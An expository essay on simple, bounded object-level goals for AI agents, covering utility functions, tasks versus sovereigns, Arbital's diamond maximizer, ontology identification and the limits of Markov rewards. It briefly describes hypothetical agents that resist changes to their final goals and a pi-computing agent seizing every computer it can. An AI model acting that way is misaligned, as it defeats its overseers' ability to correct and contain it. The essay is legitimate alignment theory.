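# Simple, bounded object-level goals for AI agents

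## What object-level goals are and how they differ from indirect ones

An object-level goal for an AI agent specifies which condition of the world counts as success, such as "This cauldron is at least 90% full of water by 1 pm." An indirect goal, such as "Find out what Alice wants and do that," gives the agent a way to find out what to pursue. Writers on AI safety are interested in simple, limited object-level goals because they might let people use a very capable machine for useful work without first writing down everything that people care about. For that to work, engineers must be able to get the machine to pursue exactly the stated condition, and the machine must eventually stop pursuing it.

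### Agents, world models and utility functions

In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve some result. One simple example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Many robot vacuums build a map of the flat as they go, including the walls, chair legs and charging dock, and use it to plan their routes. The map is a world model, an internal representation of the surroundings that the agent uses to predict what its actions will do. An agent can plan only over things in its world model, so if the map doesn't include the cat, the vacuum can't take the cat into account when it plans a route.

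A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. Take someone leaving the house under a grey sky who rates staying dry with both hands free at 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella at 8, and getting soaked at 0. Those three numbers are a small utility function. An expected-utility maximiser multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome under a given plan, adds up the results, and picks the plan with the highest total:

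expected utility of plan π = Σ P(o | π) × U(o), over all outcomes o

With a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it is worth 8 whatever the weather, so the maximiser takes it.

The utility function U can reward any outcome. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a page in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that are a good idea to run), takes its example from Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse commands a broomstick to fill a cauldron. The broomstick's utility function gives 1 to every outcome in which the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 to every other outcome. Few real systems contain an explicit utility function like this, but the idealisation is useful because whoever states a goal this way has to specify which outcomes count and by how much.

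### Three tests

Arbital's *Object-level vs. indirect goals* gives a definition of an object-level goal that amounts to three tests. The goal must involve no indirection, meaning that it identifies good and bad events itself rather than giving a procedure for identifying them. It must be complete, with no further observation or computation needed to specify it. And the agent must evaluate it directly on events or things in its world model. "Eat apples" and "win a chess game" both pass.

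The ban on further observation applies only to finding out what the goal is. The broomstick doesn't need to look at anything to learn that the cauldron should be full, but it still has to look inside to learn whether it is.

Arbital gives three examples of goals that are not object-level. The clearest is "Observe Alice, model what she wants, then do that." This goal doesn't specify which events are good or bad. The agent has to watch Alice, and perhaps reason at length about what it has seen, before it has a rule for ranking outcomes. Only then can it apply that rule to the outcomes in its world model.

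The next case sounds more definite. An engineer gives a machine a set of sensor readings, some with positive labels and some with negative ones, and has it find a compact category that covers the immediate causes of the positive readings and leaves out the negatives. The utility of an outcome is the number of events that fall in the category. Someone could know this learning procedure down to the last line of code and still have no idea what the agent will pursue. With pictures of strawberries the procedure yields one goal, and with pictures of cars another. One could reply that once the learning is over and the category is frozen, the agent has a goal that passes all three tests. That seems right. It means that whether a goal is object-level depends on the stage at which one asks, and an indirect method can deliver an object-level goal at the end. (The frozen category may of course differ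 from the one the engineer had in mind.)

In the last case, the agent has to compute an average of what all superintelligences (minds far beyond human ability) will want, weighted by some prior guess about how such minds come into being, and then act on the result. This goal may need no observation, so the agent might in principle work it out in a sealed room. It still fails, because the agent would have to do an enormous amount of computing before it could judge something as simple as eating an apple.

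An object-level goal can still be about something as hard to define as human welfare. Arbital's list of object-level goals includes maximising human happiness "for some fixed definition of happiness". But the philosopher Bostrom (2014) points out in *Superintelligence*, his book on the risks from machines much smarter than people, that no programming language has "happiness" among its basic terms. Defining the word through other high-level ideas, such as enjoyment or human potential, doesn't help, because the definition must end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. So an object-level goal is not necessarily easy to write down, and the proposals of interest here add further conditions.

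### Final and instrumental goals

The distinction between object-level and indirect goals is separate from the older one between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Arbital warns against confusing the two distinctions and uses chess to show how they differ. Getting a pawn to the eighth row as a step towards winning is an instrumental goal, but it is also object-level, because the pawn's position is a plain fact about the board. Winning the game may be the agent's final goal, and that is object-level too. Indirect goals can also be either final or instrumental. A waiter who finds out what each customer wants and brings it in order to earn a wage has a purely instrumental indirect goal, while a devoted butler might do the same for its own sake.

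Whether a goal is final or a subgoal still affects how an agent behaves. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more, but has a reason to resist changes to its final goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its current ones. For example, an agent that advances the pawn only in order to win will leave it on the seventh row if it sees a quicker checkmate, whereas an agent whose final goal is to get the pawn to the last row would lose the game to do so.

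### Simple and bounded

A goal is simple if a short description in physical terms (which object, where, when, how much) states it completely. A goal is bounded if an agent can achieve it as fully as possible by acting within a limited region and time, with limited effort. Arbital calls such a goal a "task".

Neither property follows from being object-level. The four combinations of scope and directness all have members:

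| | Object-level | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Have this cauldron at least 90% full by 1 pm, with at least 95% probability | Ask Alice which soup she wants today and put one bowl of it on her table by 1 pm |
| Unbounded | Make as many paperclips as possible | Work out what humanity would want after long reflection, and bring it about |

The cauldron's cell includes a 95% threshold because an agent that keeps trying to raise the probability of a full cauldron can always justify one more bucket. Even with the threshold, Arbital says only that the goal appears to be bounded "so far as we know".

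### Direct specification and indirect normativity

The goals that programmers could write down have tended not to be the ones that would be safe to give a very powerful agent. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with human-like values would be harder to build than one with a single simple aim, such as working out the digits of pi without end or counting every grain of sand on the island of Boracay. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a choice between two unsatisfactory options. "Calculate as many digits of pi as possible" is relatively easy to program but unlikely to result in a safe superintelligence. Implementing the "coherent extrapolated volition" of humankind, roughly what people would want if they had thought about it long and well enough, may well turn out favourably, but nobody knows how to code it.

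The goal of computing as many digits of pi as possible is simple and object-level, but much of its danger comes from the phrase "as many as possible", which gives the agent a use for every computer it can build or seize. A request for only the first thousand digits has, at least on paper, a natural end. Bounded object-level goals are meant to keep the simplicity of the pi goal without its open-endedness.

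*Superintelligence* names the two broad strategies behind these examples. In direct specification, people decide what the AI should value and program that in. In indirect normativity, they program in a procedure by which the AI works out its own standards. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, illustrates the problem with direct specification using Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Because people come to harm all the time, a superintelligent robot under this law might conclude that the safest course was to put everyone into an artificial coma. The programmers could then tighten the definition of "harm", but each repair would bring new vague terms and odd cases, as new clauses do in human legislation. Indirect normativity avoids the list of clauses, but the outcome then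 depends on the procedure, and Danaher notes that a slightly wrong one could be devastating if the machine had a decisive advantage over people.

Indirect goals can be mathematically precise. Christiano (2012) wrote one down in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He thought it did not obviously lead to terrible consequences, but denied that it was an adequate solution to the control problem.

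Sources disagree about how bad the prospects are for direct specification. *Superintelligence 14*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, observes that the familiar disaster stories show only that a few people thinking for a short while fail to produce a watertight specification, and raises the question of what a thousand researchers might manage in a decade. Davis (2014), in *Review of SuperIntelligence*, rejects the premise that ethical behaviour is especially difficult to implement. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), however, argues that a mathematically complete utility function for realistic decisions is impossible to specify, because such decisions depend on more interacting variables than any physical computer could map exhaustively.

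Even if the pessimists are right about an agent that must handle every situation well, designers could ask for less. Bostrom's book calls this approach domesticity. It may be feasible to say how a superintelligence should behave in one particular situation, even if it is extremely hard to say how it should behave in general. The designers would therefore give the AI motives that confine it to acting on a small scale, in a narrow context and by a limited set of means. A bounded object-level goal is direct specification limited in this way. Danaher cautions that the AI's notion of a small and contained effect must still agree with the human one, and that ensuring that it does is itself a serious engineering problem.

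### Tasks and sovereigns

The literature also presents this distinction as a choice between two kinds of machine. In Bostrom's vocabulary, a "sovereign" acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may be very long-range, while a "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* applies the idea of a genie, under another name, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a competence as broad as a person's. It lists several reasons why such a machine might be easier to make safe. The machine can ask its users questions before and during the work, provided it notices that something is ambiguous. It needs only as much power as the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit. The task also comes to an end. And users have less to convey, because adequately describing how to cure cancer without killing patients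 or causing other side effects is still difficult, but may be simpler than adequately describing everything that matters. Arbital suggests that moving from a sovereign to a task-directed machine might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that the people giving the orders hold an unusual amount of power while the machine is in use, and that power brings temptation.

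In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), the AI safety theorist Yudkowsky gives a preliminary list of what remains to be specified even for a task that sounds trivial, painting all the cars on Earth pink. The machine must not paint everything pink to be sure of catching every car, or use white paint under pink light because white is cheaper. It must not run over people who stand between it and a car. When someone presses the abort button, it should stop safely, and so should any machinery it has built.

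According to *Superintelligence 15*, the reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, Bostrom sees only a slight difference between genies and sovereigns, and thinks it is less clear than it seems which is safer, partly because so much depends on whoever commands a genie.

The sharpest disagreement about the value of tasks is between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, in the discussion under Arbital's page. Christiano compares a genie that asks people for each short-term objective with a machine that mostly predicts which objective they would have given and consults them only occasionally. The predicting machine has an indirect goal. Christiano thinks that asking adds little safety and puts a heavy burden on people, who would have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision. He expects the predicting machine's errors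 to be mostly harmless, because it would hardly predict that its user would order something that obviously kills the user. Yudkowsky answers that predicting people well enough is the hard part. A cautious machine might make someone a burrito without being able to predict what humanity would think of the long-run effects of AI burrito-making, and he considers building that machine plausibly "a LOT easier", though still not easy.

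Neither of them had a working system as evidence, and the argument depends on where the difficulty of alignment lies. Yudkowsky put the chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than a task-directed machine at more than 50%. But he also gave some probability to the case in which almost all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies. In that case, he reckoned, building a sovereign instead of a task-directed machine adds perhaps 1% to the work, so giving a machine the goal of filling a cauldron is very nearly as hard as giving it the goal of doing what is good for humanity.

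## Which goals can be stated as simple physical facts

Very few goals can be stated in purely physical terms. The literature's standard example of a simple physical goal is diamond. A goal defined by the number of carbon atoms in a diamond comes close to being purely physical, though physics doesn't settle every case. Most practical goals, such as filling a cauldron, also need someone to decide where a category ends, and goals such as curing cancer need judgements about what is good for people.

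### Diamond as a formula

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the problem of writing a program that would, on an impossibly large computer, make about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The purpose is to find out why it is so hard to aim an agent at a goal. The problem sets aside the complexity of human values by using a goal that seems to have a crisp definition, and the imaginary computer removes any practical limit on calculation. If researchers still can't write the program, the complexity of human values can't be the whole explanation. Arbital describes the problem as still extremely hard, and one commenter doubts that it is much easier than the problem people really care about.

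In Arbital's definition, a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. It counts as diamond while covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, join it to exactly four other carbon atoms. Let bᵢⱼ(t) be 1 if carbon atoms i and j share such a bond at time t, and 0 if they don't. Then

nᵢ(t) = Σ bᵢⱼ(t), over all other carbon atoms j

N(t) = the number of carbon atoms i for which nᵢ(t) = 4

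N(t) is the amount of diamond at one moment. To rate a whole history of the universe, Arbital adds up the time that every carbon atom spends in this condition:

U = Σᵢ ∫ [nᵢ = 4] dτᵢ

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Each atom i has its own time τᵢ, the time a clock travelling with it would measure, because relativity allows no single clock for the whole universe.

Graphite correctly scores zero, because each of its carbon atoms has only three carbon neighbours. But a fifth of the carbon in neopentane gas counts as diamond, because each molecule has one carbon atom joined to four others. Arbital's requirement is only that a definition have no "unforeseen maximum", meaning that only things people would recognise as diamond should get the top score. Neopentane doesn't violate this requirement, because the same atoms would score about five times as much in a crystal.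 Carbon with no regular lattice would violate it if every atom had four carbon neighbours, because it would score as high as diamond.

### Four hard cases

Atoms on the surface of a diamond have fewer than four carbon neighbours, so they don't count as diamond under a definition that requires four. In a cube one centimetre wide, that excludes about one atom in 20 million. In a cube two nanometres wide, it excludes roughly a quarter. The number of neighbours each atom has is a physical fact, but whether to count the outermost layer as diamond is a choice. People who simulate materials have had to make it. *Identify diamond structure*, from the manual for OVITO, a program for analysing simulated atoms, describes a filter that labels an atom fully "cubic diamond" only if all its nearest and second-nearest neighbours sit on lattice sites. Atoms near a surface or a defect get separate labels,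 and users can choose whether to count them.

Carbon-14 has eight neutrons where ordinary carbon-12 has six, and it forms the same kinds of bonds. It counts under the formula only because Arbital wrote "any number of neutrons". Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* points out that an agent that had learned about carbon before it knew of neutrons would have to decide whether the heavier atom was carbon. Carbon-14 also slowly decays into nitrogen, and each decay takes five atoms out of the count: the atom itself and its four neighbours, which now have only three carbon neighbours each. An agent maximising U would therefore have a reason to build with stable isotopes, even though the formula counts all carbon isotopes equally.

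Impurities also lower the count. Replacing one carbon atom with nitrogen lowers it by five, and a nitrogen atom beside an empty site, called a nitrogen-vacancy centre, lowers it by eight. Some people want this defect. *Nitrogen-vacancy centre in lonsdaleite* (2025) studies these defects as possible nanoscale sensors and treats diamond as their established host. The formula still works for impure diamond because it counts atoms, not stones. A goal of producing "one diamond" would need a purity limit, and a jeweller and a sensor builder would set different ones.

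Lonsdaleite, or hexagonal diamond, counts in full because every atom inside it has four carbon neighbours. It differs from ordinary diamond only in how its tetrahedra of carbon atoms stack: they all point the same way in diamond and alternate in lonsdaleite, according to *Original Ultra-hard Orthorhombic Carbon allotropes C8 with lonsdaleite-type lon topology* (2025). The entry *diamond* (2025) in the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) dictionary of terms requires a cubic structure and, in a note, calls lonsdaleite "diamond-like". Following IUPAC's definition requires a longer formula. OVITO tells the two apart by finding the neighbours of an atom's four neighbours, which gives twelve more atoms, and checking which of two standard packings those twelve form.

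Physicists can determine which stacking a sample has, though for lonsdaleite this took decades. Some scientists thought that supposed samples were flawed cubic diamond. In March 2026 Chinese researchers published measurements of pure samples about 1.5 millimetres across, which were stiffer and harder than ordinary diamond, according to Live Science's *Chinese physicists create elusive 'hexagonal diamond' that's harder than natural diamond*. A maker of drill bits might well prefer the crystal that IUPAC excludes. BC8, a denser form of carbon with twisted tetrahedra, would be another such case. *Superdiamond observed for the first time, say Chinese researchers* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) describes a reported sighting of it.

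All these verdicts depend on what a bond is. Under IUPAC's *bond* (2025), atoms are bonded if they form a group stable enough for it to be "convenient for the chemist" to treat it as a separate molecular species. A second IUPAC entry, on the "chemical bond", also considers how the potential energy behaves between the nuclei, and it includes some weak links between molecules. Stephen Wolfram's *The Practical Business of Ontology*, a 2017 essay on representing chemicals in a programming language, calls the bond "a mushy concept". Arbital leaves the details to the reader, on the grounds that any crisp definition without strange maxima will do.

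For solid diamond, the exact cutoff distance for a bond does not seem to matter. Nearest neighbours are about 0.15 nanometres apart and second-nearest about 0.25, so treating carbon atoms as bonded when they are closer than 0.18, 0.20 or 0.22 nanometres gives the same count. These cutoffs would give different counts for a melting crystal, but someone who wants a gram of diamond in a box tomorrow can ignore that case.

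### Three senses of "simple"

The diamond formula fits in a few lines only if the reader already knows what protons and covalent bonds are. When people call a goal simple, they may mean that it is short in the language of physics, short in the agent's own concepts, or easy to say.

Description length makes the first two senses precise. It is the length, usually in bits, of the shortest text that picks out a thing x in a given language L:

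K_L(x) = the length of the shortest description of x in L

The answer depends on the language. Wolfram gives two names for one molecule. The systematic chemical name runs to about 50 characters, while a notation designed for computers needs only 23. For general-purpose programming languages, a standard theorem limits how far two such lengths can differ:

K_L(x) ≤ K_M(x) + c

Here c is the length of a program that translates from language M into language L, and it doesn't depend on x. This constant hardly matters when descriptions are very long, but for a single concept it can matter more than anything else, because the translator may have to contain the concept's whole definition.

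The word "strawberry" is easy to understand but hard to define in physical terms. Arbital's *Goal-concept identification* considers a request for a strawberry, "and not a fake plastic strawberry either", and supposes that people have a pretty good idea of what they mean as long as nobody is trying to fool them. But a definition in terms of atoms would have to cover the fruit's tissues and chemistry, allow for unripe and bruised specimens, and exclude a good replica. The bacterium *E. coli* is far simpler than a strawberry plant, yet its genome has about 4.6 million letters. That is more than a megabyte at two bits per letter, and a full physical description of the bacterium would need more than its genome.

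An agent might nevertheless have short descriptions of both diamonds and strawberries. Arbital describes a hypothetical world model that already contains diamond as Category #803,844. Twenty bits can pick out any one of a million categories, so "diamond" would take about twenty bits in this language, and so would "strawberry" if the agent had a category for it. The agent might also have a category for a pattern of vibration that precedes the failure of a bearing, which people have no word for. But a twenty-bit description is useful only to someone who knows which category is which, and finding that out is a separate problem.

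Physicists can define entropy in one line, but few people could explain what it would mean to have more of it in a kitchen. A goal with a short physical formula may therefore be one that nobody has a reason to want. Engineers may also have no formula for a goal that is easy to state in ordinary language.

### Boundaries that depend on values

The discovery of carbon-14 showed that learning something new about what a thing is made of can make it unclear what belongs in an old category. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of whether we should care a lot about chimpanzees.

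Suppose someone cares about persons and has always thought of a person as an indivisible whole. They then learn that minds have parts, such as brain regions of various sizes and capacities for planning, empathy and language. Chimpanzees have smaller frontal cortexes than people, and they can plan and empathise but have no recursive language. Even if scientists agree on all of this, anyone who redefines "person" in terms of these parts has to choose which parts are enough. That choice determines whether chimpanzees count as persons, and it can't be made by measuring chimpanzee brains further.

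Arbital calls defining "diamond" and defining "person" exactly analogous. They are in structure, but the stakes are very different. If an engineer misclassifies carbon-14, some diamonds contain a few unusual atoms, whereas an agent whose definition of "person" wrongly excludes chimpanzees or some people may treat them as raw material.

Designers can make many unclear boundaries harmless by defining the goal narrowly. They could ask for one gram of cubic diamond made only of carbon's two stable isotopes, with less than one nitrogen atom per million. This would exclude almost every disputed case, and anyone who just wants diamond would lose little. Arbital raises a related possibility, that an agent might attach its goal to at least the clear case, carbon-12, and ask people about the edge cases, but it doesn't work out a method for this.

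Tight boundaries work less well for prohibitions. If an agent is ordered not to harm any person, a narrow definition of "person" leaves someone unprotected and a very wide one could forbid useful work, so somebody has to weigh these two risks against each other.

### Sorting candidate goals

| Goal | What physics supplies | What people must add |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² carbon atoms in this box at noon, each with four carbon neighbours | Nearly everything | A rule for "bond" that hardly affects the count |
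| A one-carat diamond | Mass, composition and structure | A purity limit, and a decision on lonsdaleite |
| This cauldron 90% full by 1 pm | The volume and position of the water | What "full" refers to |
| A strawberry on this plate | No short definition | The category itself, perhaps through examples |
| This patient cured of cancer | The number and location of the tumour cells | What a good outcome is for the patient |

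The cauldron goal needs only a convention for measuring how full the cauldron is, but the choice of convention changes the result. A hemispherical cauldron filled to 90% of its depth holds only about 85% of its capacity. An engineer can remove the ambiguity by adding "by volume" to the goal.

The goal of curing a patient's cancer can't be stated as a simple physical fact. "No tumour cells in this body by June" is a physical condition, but cremating the patient would meet it. Requiring the patient to be alive would still allow a permanent coma, and any further clause would have to describe health. Even a perfect map of the patient's cells wouldn't settle whether an 85-year-old should have surgery for a tumour that may never trouble them, because that depends partly on what they want from their remaining years. A narrower goal, such as making a molecule that binds to a particular protein with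 a stated strength, can be physical, but people have already made the value judgement by deciding that the molecule is worth having.

A theorem written in a proof checker's language needs none of these additions, because the language already fixes the meaning of every term. But proving it is a goal about symbols, not matter.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Tegmark (2014) argues that physical goals are the only ones we can currently program that are guaranteed to stay well defined as an AI becomes more intelligent. He imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. If the AI concluded that souls don't exist, it would have no meaningful goal. He thinks goals about energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles avoid this problem. His list of quantities that look definable also includes the computing capacity of the universe and the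 share of its matter in the form of humans or *E. coli*.

Tegmark finds no final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable. That is a serious objection to giving an AI control of the entire future, but a much weaker objection to asking it to make a gram of diamond. Tegmark accepts that most tasks people give one another are well defined, because the context and time are limited.

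### What reward functions can express

Some short, physical goals do not fit the form in which engineers usually give goals to learning machines. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward at each step and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers normally use a Markov reward function, which depends on the agent's current situation, or state, and its action, but not on earlier events. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state.

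In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied which tasks Markov rewards can express. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each kind, they proved that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state consists only of the agent's position. The acceptable policies are always going left, always going right, always going up and always going down, but no Markov reward makes exactly these four policies better than all the others.

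A smaller case, adapted from their two-state example, shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it presses a red or a blue button. Its task is to press different colours in the two rooms. Call the rewards for red and blue r₁ and b₁ in the first room and r₂ and b₂ in the second, with any discount for delay already included. The policies then earn, per round:

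acceptable: r₁ + b₂ and b₁ + r₂

unacceptable: r₁ + r₂ and b₁ + b₂

The rewards for the two acceptable policies add up to r₁ + b₁ + r₂ + b₂, and so do the rewards for the two unacceptable ones. Whatever numbers the engineer chooses, the acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones, even though "the two buttons have different colours" is a very simple physical fact.

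These failures also occur outside contrived puzzles. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested in small environments, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a reward function for a task or determine that none exists. Even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

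The trouble with the buttons goes away if the state also records which colour the agent pressed last, since the engineer can then reward a change of colour. As with description length, the answer depends on the vocabulary. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the general condition. They started from preferences between histories and the four classic axioms of rational preference, which guarantee a utility u for every history. An engineer could reward each step with the change in u, but that may require a memory of everything that has happened. A Markov reward exists only if preferences meet a fifth condition, which lets the utility split into steps:

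u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. The button task violates this condition because the value of pressing blue in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first room.

Engineers can supply the missing memory with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), for example, an agent must collect ore and take it to market. It earns 1 for gold, 1.1 for platinum and nothing if it does the steps in the wrong order. Ordinary reward machines have a fixed number of internal states, so they can't express tasks that need unlimited counting. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025) remove that limit with a richer language in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the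 Runtime Monitoring Language*. Engineers can also use several reward numbers at once. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proved that this can single out any set of deterministic policies, except in degenerate cases.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, noted that the results depend on what it means to express a task. If the task is one fixed deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But agents in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so Skalse and Abate required the reward to rank all the imperfect ones correctly too. By that standard, Markov rewards cannot express most tasks that involve caution about risk or a trade-off between several objectives. They also cannot express most instructions about what the agent could do, such as "you should always be *able* to return to the start state".

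Rewards also can't express thresholds, including the one in the cauldron goal. A 95% threshold sorts policies into two grades, good enough or not. But randomising a policy's actions can gradually shift it from filling the cauldron with 90% probability to filling it with 99% probability. Its expected reward must change gradually too, so it can't have just two values, and adding memory doesn't help. With a plain reward for a full cauldron, a 99% plan ranks above a 96% plan, so the agent again has a reason to fetch one more bucket.

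## Locating the fact in the agent's model of the world

An agent judges its plans by what its world model predicts. A goal such as "a gram of diamond in this box" therefore has an effect only if something in the model stands for diamond and the utility function looks there. Ontology identification is the problem of making that connection when nobody knows what form the model will take or how it will change. (An ontology, in this sense, is the list of basic things a model contains, such as map squares, atoms or quantum fields.)

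Arbital splits the problem into two parts. With an "unknown substrate", people don't know what diamonds ultimately consist of, because quarks may be made of undiscovered particles. With an "unknown representation", people know what a diamond is but can't find it among the agent's internal variables.

### AIXI-tl: predictions nobody can read

The clearest case of an unknown representation is AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's idealised agent. Its hypotheses about its surroundings are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into its future inputs and rewards. It gives simpler programs more weight, lowers the weight of those that predict badly, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI-tl is a finite version that considers only programs that are shorter than l bits and finish within time t. No real computer could run it at a useful size, but the diamond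 problem assumes an impossibly large computer.

Suppose an engineer gives AIXI-tl a webcam and wants it to make diamonds instead of collecting reward. She needs a function that takes any of AIXI-tl's predictive programs and returns the amount of diamond it predicts. She knows what a program's output means, because it has to match the bits from the webcam, but she knows nothing about the rest of the program. One successful program might simulate the room atom by atom, in a format she has never seen. Another, in Arbital's example, might simulate a whole universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, and get its predictions by giving that civilisation a motive to guess the webcam's next bits. To count diamonds with this program, her function would have to decode the universe, find the civilisation and read its thoughts, and this would work only if the civilisation had worked out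 how much diamond there was outside the simulation.

AIXI-tl can therefore pursue only goals about its own inputs. As de Blanc (2011) notes in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, such goals do avoid the ontology problem, because the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. He finds this unsatisfactory, since people who build agents care about the environment and an input is only a proxy for it. (Pictures of diamonds would do as well as diamonds, which is a difficulty of its own.)

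### AIXI-atomic: a model with only one kind of physics

The obvious remedy is to require every hypothesis to be in a format the engineer can read. Arbital's AIXI-atomic considers only universes of classical atoms, roughly the physics of 1900. It represents each atom as a token in memory, with a number for the element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the carbon tokens whose lists contain exactly four other carbons. For simplicity, Arbital stipulates that these classical rules somehow reproduce everything physicists had observed by the time the agent was built, and that the agent knows how events in a simulated universe would appear on its webcam.

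Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. An ordinary universe of classical atoms can't explain them, but such a universe could contain an enormous computer, made of these atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. That is the simplest hypothesis left, so AIXI-atomic comes to believe it. It now thinks the stones in a jeweller's window are patterns in the computer's memory and contain no carbon. It therefore tries to make diamond in the universe outside the computer, and Arbital says only that it isn't obvious what this would lead it to do.

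Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses would not be enough. Suppose the engineer adds them but leaves the utility function unchanged, so that it returns 0 whenever it finds no type-6 tokens. After the experiments, the agent gives quantum physics a probability of 99.9999%. The quantum universes now contribute 0.999999 × 0 to the expected utility of every plan, however much diamond it produces. The agent therefore chooses between plans based only on the remaining one-in-a-million chance that atoms are basic and a giant computer is fooling it, and it behaves just like AIXI-atomic despite its excellent physics.

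Asking for less diamond doesn't help either. An agent of this kind with the goal of making one gram would still look for that gram outside the simulation, because limits on time or quantity don't correct a mistake in what the goal refers to. Arbital recommends avoiding designs that depend on knowing the final laws of physics, or at least marking that dependence clearly, since people have known about quantum fields for only about a century.

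### Rebinding, and a method for small models

A chemist who wanted diamonds before learning about the atomic nucleus in 1911 still wanted them afterward. The commonsense view is that "carbon atom" had always meant an atom with six protons in its nucleus, setting aside edge cases such as carbon-14. Arbital calls reattaching a goal to a changed model in this way "utility rebinding" and states that nobody has a candidate formula for it.

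For a narrow class of models, though, de Blanc does have one. He assumes that programmers write a utility function U₀ over the states of an old model they understand, and that the agent then adopts a better model. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. A table T gives the probability that an action moves the world from one state to another, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The translation φ assigns to every new state s a probability distribution over the old states r. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

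U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U₀(r), over all old states r

De Blanc chooses φ, along with a translation ψ in the other direction, so that each model can simulate the other as well as possible. If one starts in a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, the answer should match the new model's own prediction. The mismatch between a correct distribution p and an approximation q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

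D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))

The penalty is zero when the two agree and grows as q gives less probability to what actually happens. The best pair of translations minimises the sum of these penalties over all actions and sensor readings, in both directions.

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor. It believes the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the one at the right end. It can move left or right, and its sensors tell it only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five cells. The table below shows the best translation found in ten runs of his program and the value that translation gives each cell. The last column applies the same translation to a goal he didn't try, standing in the old third cell.

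| New cell | Counterpart in the old model | Value for "right end" | Value for "third cell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as hoped, but the other goal shows that this result involved luck. In the old corridor, the third cell was both third from the left and second from the right. In the new corridor, those are different cells, and the method selects the one second from the right. It can't determine which of the two the programmers cared about, because it compares only how the models behave.

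The translation also loses information. If the agent stands in the new middle cell and moves right, it always arrives in cell 4. Going through the old model instead gives cell 4 a probability of only 36% and cell 5 about 50%.

Symmetry causes a worse failure. If an agent switches between two rooms at every step, and the rooms look identical to its sensors, swapping the rooms' labels changes no prediction. A translation that swaps the labels therefore gets the same perfect score as one that doesn't. The goal "be in the first room at noon" could become "be in the second room at noon" even if the new model were an exact copy of the old one.

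De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It requires the sensors and motors to stay the same, and his search got stuck in several local optima even in the corridor. The calculation is also intractable for large models, since a world of just 300 on-off switches has about 10⁹⁰ states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Why the problem arrives before new physics

According to Arbital, a realistic agent would model the world at several levels rather than atom by atom, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane, atoms when it does chemistry, and nuclei when it does nuclear engineering. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly describes current research in which different models represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what helps with prediction and decisions.

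Such an agent can change how it represents a thing without learning anything new about what the thing is. Suppose a kitchen robot stores how full the cauldron is, as a fraction, in variable 17, and its utility function assigns high utility when variable 17 exceeds 0.9. After more training, the robot finds it more efficient to store the cauldron's shape and the volume of water in it, and variable 17 now holds the room's temperature on some scale. The unchanged utility function would reward a warm kitchen. Arbital expects computational discoveries about how to represent diamonds more efficiently to come well before any discovery about what diamonds are.

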